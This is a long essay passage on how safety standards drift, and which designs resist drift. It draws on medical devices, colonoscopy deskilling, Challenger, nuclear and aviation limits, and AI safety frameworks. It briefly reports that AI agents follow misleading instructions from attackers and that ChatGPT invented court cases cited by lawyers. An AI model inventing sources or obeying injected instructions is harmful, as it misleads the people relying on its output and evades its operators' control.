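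In 2018 the FDA proposed publishing the names of medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices, called predicates, that were more than ten years old. It dropped the focus on age after hearing objections. An old implant may have decades of safety data behind it, whereas recent software may have better protection against hackers. In 2023 the agency instead drafted recommendations that companies choose a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established methods, that performs at least as well as expected, that has no unresolved safety problems, and that has never been recalled because of its design.

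These recommendations would stop companies from copying devices known to be bad, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a series of small, unnoticed declines. They also aren't binding, and FDA's device center still listed them as "under construction" in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

### When people get worse at the job

If a safety standard requires AI to perform as well as a human, it depends on how well humans perform. Using AI could lower that standard if people lose skills they no longer practice.

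In a Polish study published in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a loss among 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before and after their four clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Once the clinics had the AI, the doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

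| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). This may be because the doctors had come to rely on the AI to point out growths and searched less carefully without it.

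The study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the doctors were also much busier. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may miss more. The patients in the two periods may have differed too. Most trials have found that such AI helps doctors find more adenomas, yet the detection rate with AI was lower than the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. Three months is long enough to change a habit, but it is a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill.

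Whatever the cause, the AI's apparent benefit depends on when someone measures the doctors' unaided performance. Detection with AI is 2.9 points higher than the doctors' unaided rate after the AI arrived, but 3.1 points lower than their rate before it arrived. A hospital that measured only the later period would see an improvement. A new AI tool that had to beat unaided doctors would also face an easier test than it would have a few months earlier, without anyone having decided to make it easier.

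Some loss of skill may be worth accepting. If AI were always available and doctors using it found more cancers than they ever had alone, patients would be better off even if those doctors became worse at finding cancers without it. The lost skill would matter mainly when the AI failed. It would also matter to a regulator judging the next system, who could no longer compare it with doctors as skilled as those who worked before AI.

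### Worse drivers and safer-looking cars

Drivers can get worse without any help from AI. About 36,100 people died on American roads in 2019, and the annual toll rose above 40,000 between 2021 and 2023 before falling back to near its old level. If a law had allowed self-driving cars to cause as many deaths as human drivers did, the limit would have loosened by more than a tenth within a few years and then tightened again. (This ignores changes in how much people drove.)

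The public might also accept looser standards if people who see bad driving around them decide that a computer is unlikely to do worse. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*, tested this with a Pew survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024. Respondents rated how serious a problem speeding, drunk driving, phone use and three other dangers posed in their area, and said whether AI would drive someone better or worse than a person would.

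Among people with similar attitudes to AI in general, those who saw more dangerous driving rated AI's driving slightly higher. But people who saw more dangerous driving also tended to be more negative about AI in general, and people with more negative attitudes rated its driving lower. On a four-point scale, the first effect was 0.037 points and the second was −0.025, so they almost canceled out. The remaining 0.012 could easily be chance.

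The survey therefore offers little sign that bad driving makes Americans more willing to accept AI drivers. It is also a rather indirect test. Rafe and Das measured how bad people thought local driving was, not whether it had become worse, and people can rate AI above a human driver without accepting more crashes from it. The small positive link may not be about driving, since people who saw more dangerous driving also rated AI more highly at writing news stories.

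Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles for self-driving vehicles, with the aim that the vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", rather than average ones. A careful and competent driver doesn't text at the wheel or drive drunk, however many real drivers do, so the standard wouldn't automatically loosen if British drivers became more reckless.

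The "careful and competent driver" standard could still loosen indirectly, because someone has to decide what such a driver would do. British courts already use almost the same words to define careless driving. If nearly everyone began to drive a little faster in the rain, judges and officials might gradually come to consider that competent. The driving test and the Highway Code, the official book of road rules, make this less likely because they describe good driving in writing.

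The Act's second aim is for self-driving vehicles to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. This comparison does depend on real drivers, and the worse they become, the easier it is for a self-driving car to improve on them. But the principles have to serve both aims, so a car that is merely safer than bad drivers shouldn't qualify.

### When warning signs become normal

Seven astronauts died in January 1986 when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. Hot gas had escaped from one of the booster rockets through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The gas should never have reached the O-rings, but engineers had found one partly burned after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more damage after several later flights.

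In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how the damage came to seem acceptable. Each time engineers found damage, they investigated it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable through the official procedures. They came to expect damage that had once surprised them, and they judged the next case against it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

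On one space shuttle flight, hot gas burned about a third of the way through an O-ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, objected that the O-rings weren't designed to burn at all, so the burning was evidence of a fault in the joint rather than a safety margin.

The shuttle's record also seemed more reassuring than it was. Before Challenger's last launch, all 24 shuttle flights had returned safely. But even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would be about a 38% chance of completing 24 without one. If an organization loosens its standards slightly after each success, the changes may therefore add up to a large one before its first failure.

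In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies are doing something similar with AI. As the programmer Simon Willison summarizes the argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, companies increasingly let AI models take actions with real consequences, even though the models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies check less or stop checking, and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

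Willison describes the normalization of deviance as organizations getting away with ignoring safety rules until ignoring them becomes part of their culture. Vaughan found something a little different at NASA, where people largely followed the rules. An inspector could catch a company that skips a required check much more easily than one that does every check but gradually changes what it counts as a pass.

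Rehberger's argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurement. A company may have good reason to check an AI system less if the system has become more reliable. To distinguish this from drift, we would need to know whether the company tested the system before relaxing its checks or had simply gone a few months without an accident. A period without accidents is especially weak evidence about security, because attackers may not have tried yet.

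Data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, give mixed evidence on whether users relax their oversight as they gain experience. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let the tool act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the tool more often while it was working. They may have stopped checking every step because they had learned when to step in. The data cover individual users, and practices inside companies are harder to observe.

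### Open decisions

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will use if they find them. Companies revise these documents often, and governments have been changing their laws as well. These are some of the main changes between January 2025 and February 2026:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
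| January 2025 | President Trump revokes an order that required developers to share safety test results with the US government | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, and says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes some insider threats from its stricter security standard, then applies that standard to a model for the first time | Both |
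| August 2025 | The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply | Tighter |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework | Tighter |
| September 2025 | California passes a law requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it | Tighter |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due in August 2026 | Looser |
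| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fall short, whatever its rivals do, and promises regular public risk reports | Mostly looser |

Some standards tightened while others loosened. Laws that place duties on developers became stricter in Europe and California while the US government loosened its own requirements, and OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion a few months before Google DeepMind added a similar risk to those it tracks. Counting the changes wouldn't show which way standards moved overall, since some matter far more than others.

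Someone decided on and announced each of these changes, and critics could object, so none of them was drift in itself. Anthropic, for instance, argued that it would do little good to stop while less careful companies carried on. People can disagree with that reasoning, but they know what the company decided and why.

An open decision can still make drift possible later. OpenAI's clause about rivals makes part of its framework depend on what other companies do. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment under the clause and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But if every developer promised only to be a little safer than its least careful rival, that rival would in effect set the standard for all of them. If it then became more careless, the others could loosen their own standards step by step, as can happen along a chain of medical devices.

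Standards can also loosen while the text of a framework stays the same. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's staff decide what is sufficient. They might ask for less evidence after several launches have gone well, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings. California's law requires large developers to publish and explain any important change to their frameworks within 30 days. A change in what the staff consider sufficient wouldn't alter the document, so the company might have nothing to publish.

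## Which safety standards would resist loosening?

A fixed number in a safety framework would make it harder for a company's staff to loosen the standard without changing the text, but it wouldn't prevent every kind of loosening. Any standard depends on something that can change, such as how many people use a system or what officials compare it with. This table lists some designs and what could still move each of them:

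| Design | Example | What could still move it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on a rate | Catastrophic failures per flight hour | More use, which raises total harm at the same rate |
| Cap on total harm | Fishing quotas | Pressure to raise the cap, or harm that nobody counts |
| Limit set as a share of other risks | US nuclear safety goals | A rise or fall in the other risks |
| Fixed historical reference | Ecological status of European lakes | A new estimate of what the past was like |
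| Duty to keep reducing risk | British workplace safety law | Opinions about what is reasonable, or repeal |
| At least as safe as existing systems | French public transport | The choice of comparison |
| No step backwards | French environmental law | A later law |
| Reporting, investigation and penalties | Air accidents, fake court citations | Reporting thresholds, or failures that nobody notices |
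| Rules set by panels of citizens | Fischhoff's 1994 proposal | The panel members' own idea of normal |

### Fixed numbers

Civil aviation has had a fixed number for about half a century. Under guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), any failure that would normally destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains where this came from. In the 1960s, British officials working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

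1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion for each possible failure has not changed since Concorde, but it is somewhat flexible. The FAA may accept a calculated probability of three in a billion as being "on the order of" one in a billion. The overall risk also depends on the number of possible failures, which officials guessed to be 100. An aircraft with 300 could meet the limit for each one and still be three times as dangerous as they intended.

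The FAA supplements the number with other rules. In general, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. And a calculation that a failure is very unlikely isn't enough if experience shows that it can happen. These rules make it harder for people to talk themselves into accepting a warning sign, as NASA's engineers did with the burned O-rings.

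AI developers couldn't simply copy the aviation limit. Aircraft engineers can often estimate how likely a system is to fail by combining the known failure rates of its parts. Nobody can do this for a language model, so a developer would have to rely on testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, they would need about three billion. A fixed limit for AI would have to be loose enough to test, or come with safeguards that don't depend on the model.

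The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has fixed limits for the risk of death. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk of more than 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". These limits are guidelines that HSE doesn't apply rigidly.

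The upper limits would do little to prevent drift because, in HSE's words, they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture, forestry and related industries died at work, as did about 1 in 21,000 in construction. The agriculture and forestry rate could have risen nearly 13-fold before it reached the limit. A limit on AI errors set far above what current systems achieve would leave similar room for errors to increase.

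Fixing a limit stops later drift but can also preserve earlier drift, because regulators may base the limit on risks that people already tolerate. Risktec, a consultancy, explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that people in high-risk groups already faced. Under another HSE guideline, the chance of an accident killing at least 50 people at an industrial site should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the risk from the oil and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

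### When use grows

A fixed limit on the failure rate allows more total harm as use grows. If 100 industrial sites each only just met HSE's guideline, Britain could expect an accident that killed at least 50 people about once every 50 years. With 1,000 such sites, it could expect one about every five years, although no site would have broken the guideline.

The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) partly deals with this by defining an "extremely improbable" failure as one that is not expected to happen in the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. Suppose 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would then have about a 9% chance of ever happening. With 10,000 airplanes the chance rises to 59%, and it is hard to call the failure unexpected, so for a large fleet the definition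 is stricter than a limit of one in a billion per hour.

A regulator could cap total harm directly. Fisheries managers set a quota for the whole catch, however many boats there are. In 1990 the US Congress capped sulfur dioxide from power plants at about nine million tons a year, regardless of how much electricity they produced. For an AI system, the permitted failure rate would be the cap divided by the number of uses. With a cap of 100 serious errors a year, a system used a million times a year could fail once in 10,000 uses, and one used 100 million times could fail only once in a million.

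Some limits on total harm are also rates. In 1980 a committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed limits on the deaths that reactors could cause across society, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The upper limit was ten delayed cancer deaths for every ten billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than a large reactor produces in a year, so twice as many reactors could cause twice as many deaths. The committee allowed this because it estimated that pollution from a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity would kill between 10 and 200 people.

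The coal comparison points to a problem with capping the harm from AI alone. If an AI that reads scans makes half as many serious mistakes as the doctors it replaces, its total mistakes will grow as more hospitals adopt it, but patients will be safer. A cap makes more sense if it covers the mistakes of doctors and AI together, or if it applies to uses such as made-up news, where AI adds errors without replacing worse ones.

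The NRC eventually adopted goals that instead limited a nuclear plant's risks relative to other risks. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer. The policy influenced how officials decided whether to require improvements, but it was not a regulation.

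These fixed percentages apply to death rates that change. About 95,000 Americans died in accidents in 1986, when the NRC finalized the goals, and about 227,000 did in 2022. The rate per person rose by about 70%, largely because of drug overdoses, most of which official statistics count as accidents. Read literally, the accident goal would let a reactor be 70% more dangerous because more people were dying from fentanyl. America's age-adjusted cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, so a limit tied to that rate would have tightened. In practice, NRC analysts have often used fixed numbers calculated from 1980s death rates, which avoids both changes.

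### Measuring from an undisturbed past

European water law deals with shifting baselines more directly. Under the Water Framework Directive of 2000, governments judge each river or lake against its "reference conditions", meaning the state it would be in with little or no human disturbance. IEEP's *Water Framework Directive* (2022) explains that all waters must reach "good status" unless a specific exemption applies.

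Scientists express the result as a ratio from 0 to 1. If an undisturbed lake of a certain type would have 40 kinds of water insect and a particular lake has 22, that lake's ratio is 0.55. According to *Macrophyte assessment in European lakes*, a comparison of how countries assess lake plants, some countries divide the scale into five equal classes. On that scale, the lake would be rated "moderate" and fail. But if scientists compared it with the best lakes they could find today, and those had 30 kinds, its ratio would be 0.73. It would then be rated "good" and pass, even though it still had only 22 kinds of insect.

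This can happen when nobody has a record of the undisturbed state. Greece has almost no lakes unaffected by people, and little historical data. *A new WFD—compliant littoral macroinvertebrate index for monitoring and assessment* therefore sets its reference values at the level that only the top 5% of 109 recent samples exceeded. The researchers checked the results with other methods, but a reference based on recent samples can still count existing damage as natural. *Comparing nutrient reference concentrations in Nordic countries with focus on lowland rivers* reports that lowland rivers without significant disturbance are also rare, so scientists there may have to use models, historical records or expert judgment.

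Even a well-documented past can stop being a fair comparison. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, a study of Lake Sanabria in Spain, concludes that climate change will require revising the reference conditions for lakes. Norway's system for assessing ecosystems uses the climate of 1961–1990 as a baseline. Specifying the years makes the choice easy to see and debate, but *Panel-based assessment of ecosystem condition* notes that most biological monitoring in Norway began only in the early 2000s, after that period had ended.

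The directive hasn't made most of Europe's surface waters healthy. The European Environment Agency reported in 2024 that only 37% had good or high ecological status, although the original deadline was 2015. But the directive's fixed reference has kept this failure visible, whereas a standard based on what people were used to might have passed many of the waters that fell short.

For AI, the equivalent would be a record of how well people did a job before AI arrived, and how well the earliest AI systems did it. A hospital could save a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses, along with the answers of doctors who had never used AI. Without an earlier figure to compare against, the Polish clinics could not have seen that their doctors' unaided detection rate had fallen. A company replacing its telephone staff with a chatbot could keep a sample of calls, with customers' permission, and record how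 often the staff gave wrong answers.

If the questions in a saved test become public, developers may train a model on them, deliberately or not, and the model will then score higher than its ability warrants. Old questions can also become irrelevant, for example when doctors start using a better scanner. It would help to keep the test secret, give new systems both old and new questions for a few years, and publish the results side by side, so that people can see how much of a change in scores comes from the new questions.

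It is already becoming harder to measure how people work without AI. In February 2026 METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, reported that it was struggling to recruit software developers who would do half of their tasks without AI. Those who agree may be unusual, so their results could be a poor guide to how programmers worked in 2021. For jobs where AI is only now arriving, a record of work without it would be easier to make now than later.

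### Rules that move one way

British employers must keep reducing risks, even below HSE's limits, until further reduction is not reasonably practicable. A court explained in 1949 that employers could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a machine guard costs £100,000 and prevents injuries valued at £60,000. The guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the law might still require it.

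This duty tends to tighten the standard as technology improves, because a precaution that was once too expensive may become cheap. HSE also expects periodic reviews to check for new knowledge and techniques. Under the same duty, an AI developer couldn't keep a 5% error rate just because it was legal last year, if a modest expense would now cut it to 2%.

But people still have to decide what is reasonable, and HSE acknowledges that standards and public expectations change over time. It relies heavily on good industry practice, so if every company gradually did fewer checks, that might start to look like good practice. HSE tries to prevent this by using authoritative sources such as official codes, and by reviewing whether established practice is out of date.

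A government can also abolish the duty. American nuclear rules have long required companies to keep radiation doses below fixed limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). On 1 July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping ALARA but keeping the limits, arguing that ALARA can add cost and complexity without a measurable safety benefit (NRC, 2026).

The proposal is a good test of how well a fixed limit works by itself. American radiation workers may receive up to 5 rem a year, but their average dose under ALARA has been well below that (McDermott, 2026, *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*). The NRC and the industry expect doses to stay low, partly because working in areas with more radiation is slow and expensive. Kathryn Higley, who heads a council that advises on radiation protection, told McDermott that the United States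 may need to move toward the international recommendation of 2 rem a year on average if ALARA is eliminated.

The NRC's reasoning is also a little awkward. Its draft would still assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). On that assumption, a worker whose yearly dose rose from 0.5 to 5 rem would face ten times the added risk while staying within the limit. Still, ALARA may not be worthwhile in every case. Higley gives the example of a worker who wears a respirator to avoid a small dose but may be harmed more by the heat.

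In late August the NRC was still preparing to abandon the rule (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). If it does, the standard will loosen through a public decision rather than gradual drift. The commission published its reasons and invited comments, and critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists could point to specific changes, including raising one emissions standard from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

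France requires a new tram, metro or other guided public transport system to be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. In 2021 the government applied a similar rule to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles. Someone has to choose the comparable system, so the rule shares some weaknesses with the American system for comparing medical devices. As with updates to medical AI, regulators could prevent a slow decline in safety by comparing each new system with all its predecessors.

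The word "overall" matters too, because a shuttle that injured more cyclists could still pass if it injured fewer passengers. European water law is stricter about this kind of trade. Governments must keep rivers and lakes from deteriorating, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a drop of one class in any element, such as fish, counts as deterioration even if the overall class stays the same. Google's AI Overviews became more accurate while their links became less reliable, so they would have failed a test like the court's, though they might have passed one like the French test.

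Some laws forbid weakening existing rules. Since 2016, French law has included a principle of non-regression, under which environmental protection can only improve, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 2017 France's highest administrative court used it to strike down part of a decree that exempted some projects from environmental assessment. But the principle is an ordinary law, so it binds ministers more than it binds parliament. In 2020 parliament let sugar-beet growers temporarily use pesticides that the 2016 law had banned, and the Constitutional Council allowed it.

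A non-regression rule for AI would have the same weakness, and it could also entrench mistakes. A pointless testing requirement adopted in 2026 would be hard to repeal. The French wording partly allows for this, since new knowledge can show that a weaker-looking rule protects people just as well.

### Keeping failures visible

A limit does little good if nobody knows when a system has exceeded it. After an American plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticize aviation regulators as well as airlines. The board can't order changes, but its recommendations are public, and so are the Federal Aviation Administration's replies. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

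Reports of small failures are especially useful against drift, because those are the first failures people stop mentioning. But the definition of a reportable failure can change. Since 2021, the US government has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and in June 2025 it relaxed the requirements for some of those crashes. Comparisons of crash counts before and after that date have to account for the change, because a drop in reports may not mean that the roads became safer. A rise in reports can also be misleading if people have only become more willing to report.

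Legal liability does not depend on anyone setting an acceptable failure rate. Each person harmed by a system can claim compensation, so the company owes more as the total harm grows. The EU has revised its product liability law to cover software, including AI, and the new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Liability works best when one person suffers a large loss and can trace it to the system, so it does little about small everyday errors.

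Judges have repeatedly had to respond to lawyers citing cases that AI invented. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a list of court decisions involving such material. By April 2026 it had more than 1,200 entries, about 800 of them from the United States. If judges had got used to fake citations, as Twitter users got used to cold weather, the penalties should have shrunk.

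The most severe penalties have grown:

| Date | Court | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Federal court, New York | $5,000 |
| May 2025 | Federal court, California | About $31,000, from two law firms |
| July 2025 | Federal court, Alabama | Public reprimand and removal of three lawyers from the case |
| February 2026 | Federal appeals court, New Orleans | $2,500 |
| March 2026 | Federal appeals court, Cincinnati | $15,000 from each of two lawyers, plus costs |
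| By April 2026 | Federal court, Oregon | About $110,000 in fines and costs |

The judge in Alabama explained that fines and embarrassment were evidently not deterring lawyers. The judge treated the frequency of the failure as a reason to punish it more harshly, rather than getting used to it.

However, the largest penalty on record can never fall, and 1,200 cases would probably include a more extreme penalty than a dozen would, even if judges' standards had not changed. The $2,500 fine in February 2026 was half the 2023 fine. Many people on Charlotin's list represented themselves and got only a warning. The evidence fits a standard that has held for lawyers and become stricter in the worst cases. To find out whether the typical penalty has changed, researchers would need to compare similar cases from each year, accounting for how many citations were fake and whether the lawyer admitted it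 promptly.

Fake citations are also unusually easy to police. The lawyer on the other side has a strong reason to check them, a search can prove that a case doesn't exist, and the person who signed the brief is responsible for it. Most chatbot errors have none of these features. A court may keep punishing invented cases while becoming used to mistakes that are harder to spot, such as an AI's slightly wrong summary of a real case.

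### Who decides in Europe

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, because lawmakers decided that their risk was unacceptable. For "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and medical devices, the law requires the risk that remains after safeguards to be "judged acceptable". It sets no numerical limit on that risk and leaves the judgment to the company that makes the system.

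The company must document how it manages risk and state how accurate the system is, and public authorities can check. European standards bodies are working out the details. Independent assessors must examine some products before they go on sale, but in many cases the company assesses itself. In May 2026 the EU's negotiators agreed to postpone these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

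Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to meet them. Most of the large makers have signed it, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Each company that signs that chapter must define in advance what would make a severe risk acceptable, using measurable thresholds such as a level of model capability, and leave a margin for error. If a risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

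The code would make some kinds of drift easier to catch. Companies must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, review them at least once a year and record how and why they change them. They must also report serious incidents, within ten days if a model may have contributed to someone's death. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

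But companies still write the criteria, and officials have to decide whether those are good enough. The code often refers to the state of the art, which depends on what other developers do. Everyone has to keep up when the leading companies improve their safeguards, but officials will have fewer good examples to point to if those companies all relax theirs a little. The AI Office could guard against this by keeping the criteria companies submitted in the first year and asking them to justify any later criteria that allow more risk.

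### Asking the public

The people whom AI may harm have little direct say in safety standards. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposed giving them one by treating a technology as acceptable only if its benefits outweighed its risks for every member of society. This is much stricter than requiring total benefits to exceed total harm, a test that could justify making a few people miserable for the sake of everyone else.

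Fischhoff knew that society couldn't ask everyone about every technology. He suggested that a random sample of citizens work through the issues, as a jury does, with experts helping them understand the choices. They would set general rules about how much benefit people should get in return for a given risk. Scientists would then estimate the risks and benefits of each technology and apply the rules. A technology would have to satisfy only people with "reasonable" attitudes to risk, so that a few people couldn't block everything.

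AI Overviews might fail this test because they harm people like the Munich publisher, who don't benefit from them. An average error rate would not show this problem. To pass, Google would have to prevent such errors or compensate the people it harmed.

Fischhoff's proposal would not produce a fixed number, because he still thought a society shouldn't apply one level of risk to every technology. That makes his standard more sensible than a rigid limit, but also easier to change. A panel in 2046 might consist largely of people who had always lived with AI mistakes, and its members' idea of a reasonable attitude could differ from today's.

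A second panel would at least show whether attitudes had changed, provided it considered the same cases as the first. Organizers could tell only half of its members how often people and AI systems made mistakes in 2026. If the informed half set stricter rules, a likely reason for the difference would be that the others had forgotten the earlier error rates. If both halves accepted more errors than the 2026 panel had, they might have better reasons than forgetting, which they could explain.

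### What strict limits cost

A standard that is hard to loosen can also keep out systems that would save lives. In a 2017 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Groves modeled American road deaths in hundreds of possible futures. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them at 10% saved more lives in nearly all the futures, and in many it saved more than half a million lives over several decades.

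The early cars did so well partly because Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving cars would keep improving, and that being on the road would help them improve. If regulators allow a car that is 10% safer and then stop demanding progress, most of that benefit could disappear. So their result supports a low entry requirement followed by a requirement to keep improving, rather than a standard that stays at 10%.

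Regulators can also revise a fixed limit when they learn that it does more harm than good. They would publish the old limit next to the new one, explain what had changed, and let people object. The NRC's proposal to drop ALARA shows that officials can do this even with a 50-year-old principle. It also shows that openness doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a government in a hurry can publish weak reasons and go ahead. A proper review also takes time, and more people die if it delays a safer car.

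An exception to a safety standard is less likely to become normal if it expires automatically than if it continues until somebody objects. For example, a regulator might let a limited number of self-driving cars operate below the usual standard for two years, on condition that the company reports every crash. The permission would then end unless officials gave new reasons to renew it.

A safety standard could compare self-driving cars with human drivers in a fixed year. For example, a rule might require the cars to cause at least 10% fewer deaths per mile than American drivers did in 2019, and 50% fewer after five years. The cars could start saving lives before they met the 50% requirement, and the standard would not loosen if people's driving skills declined.
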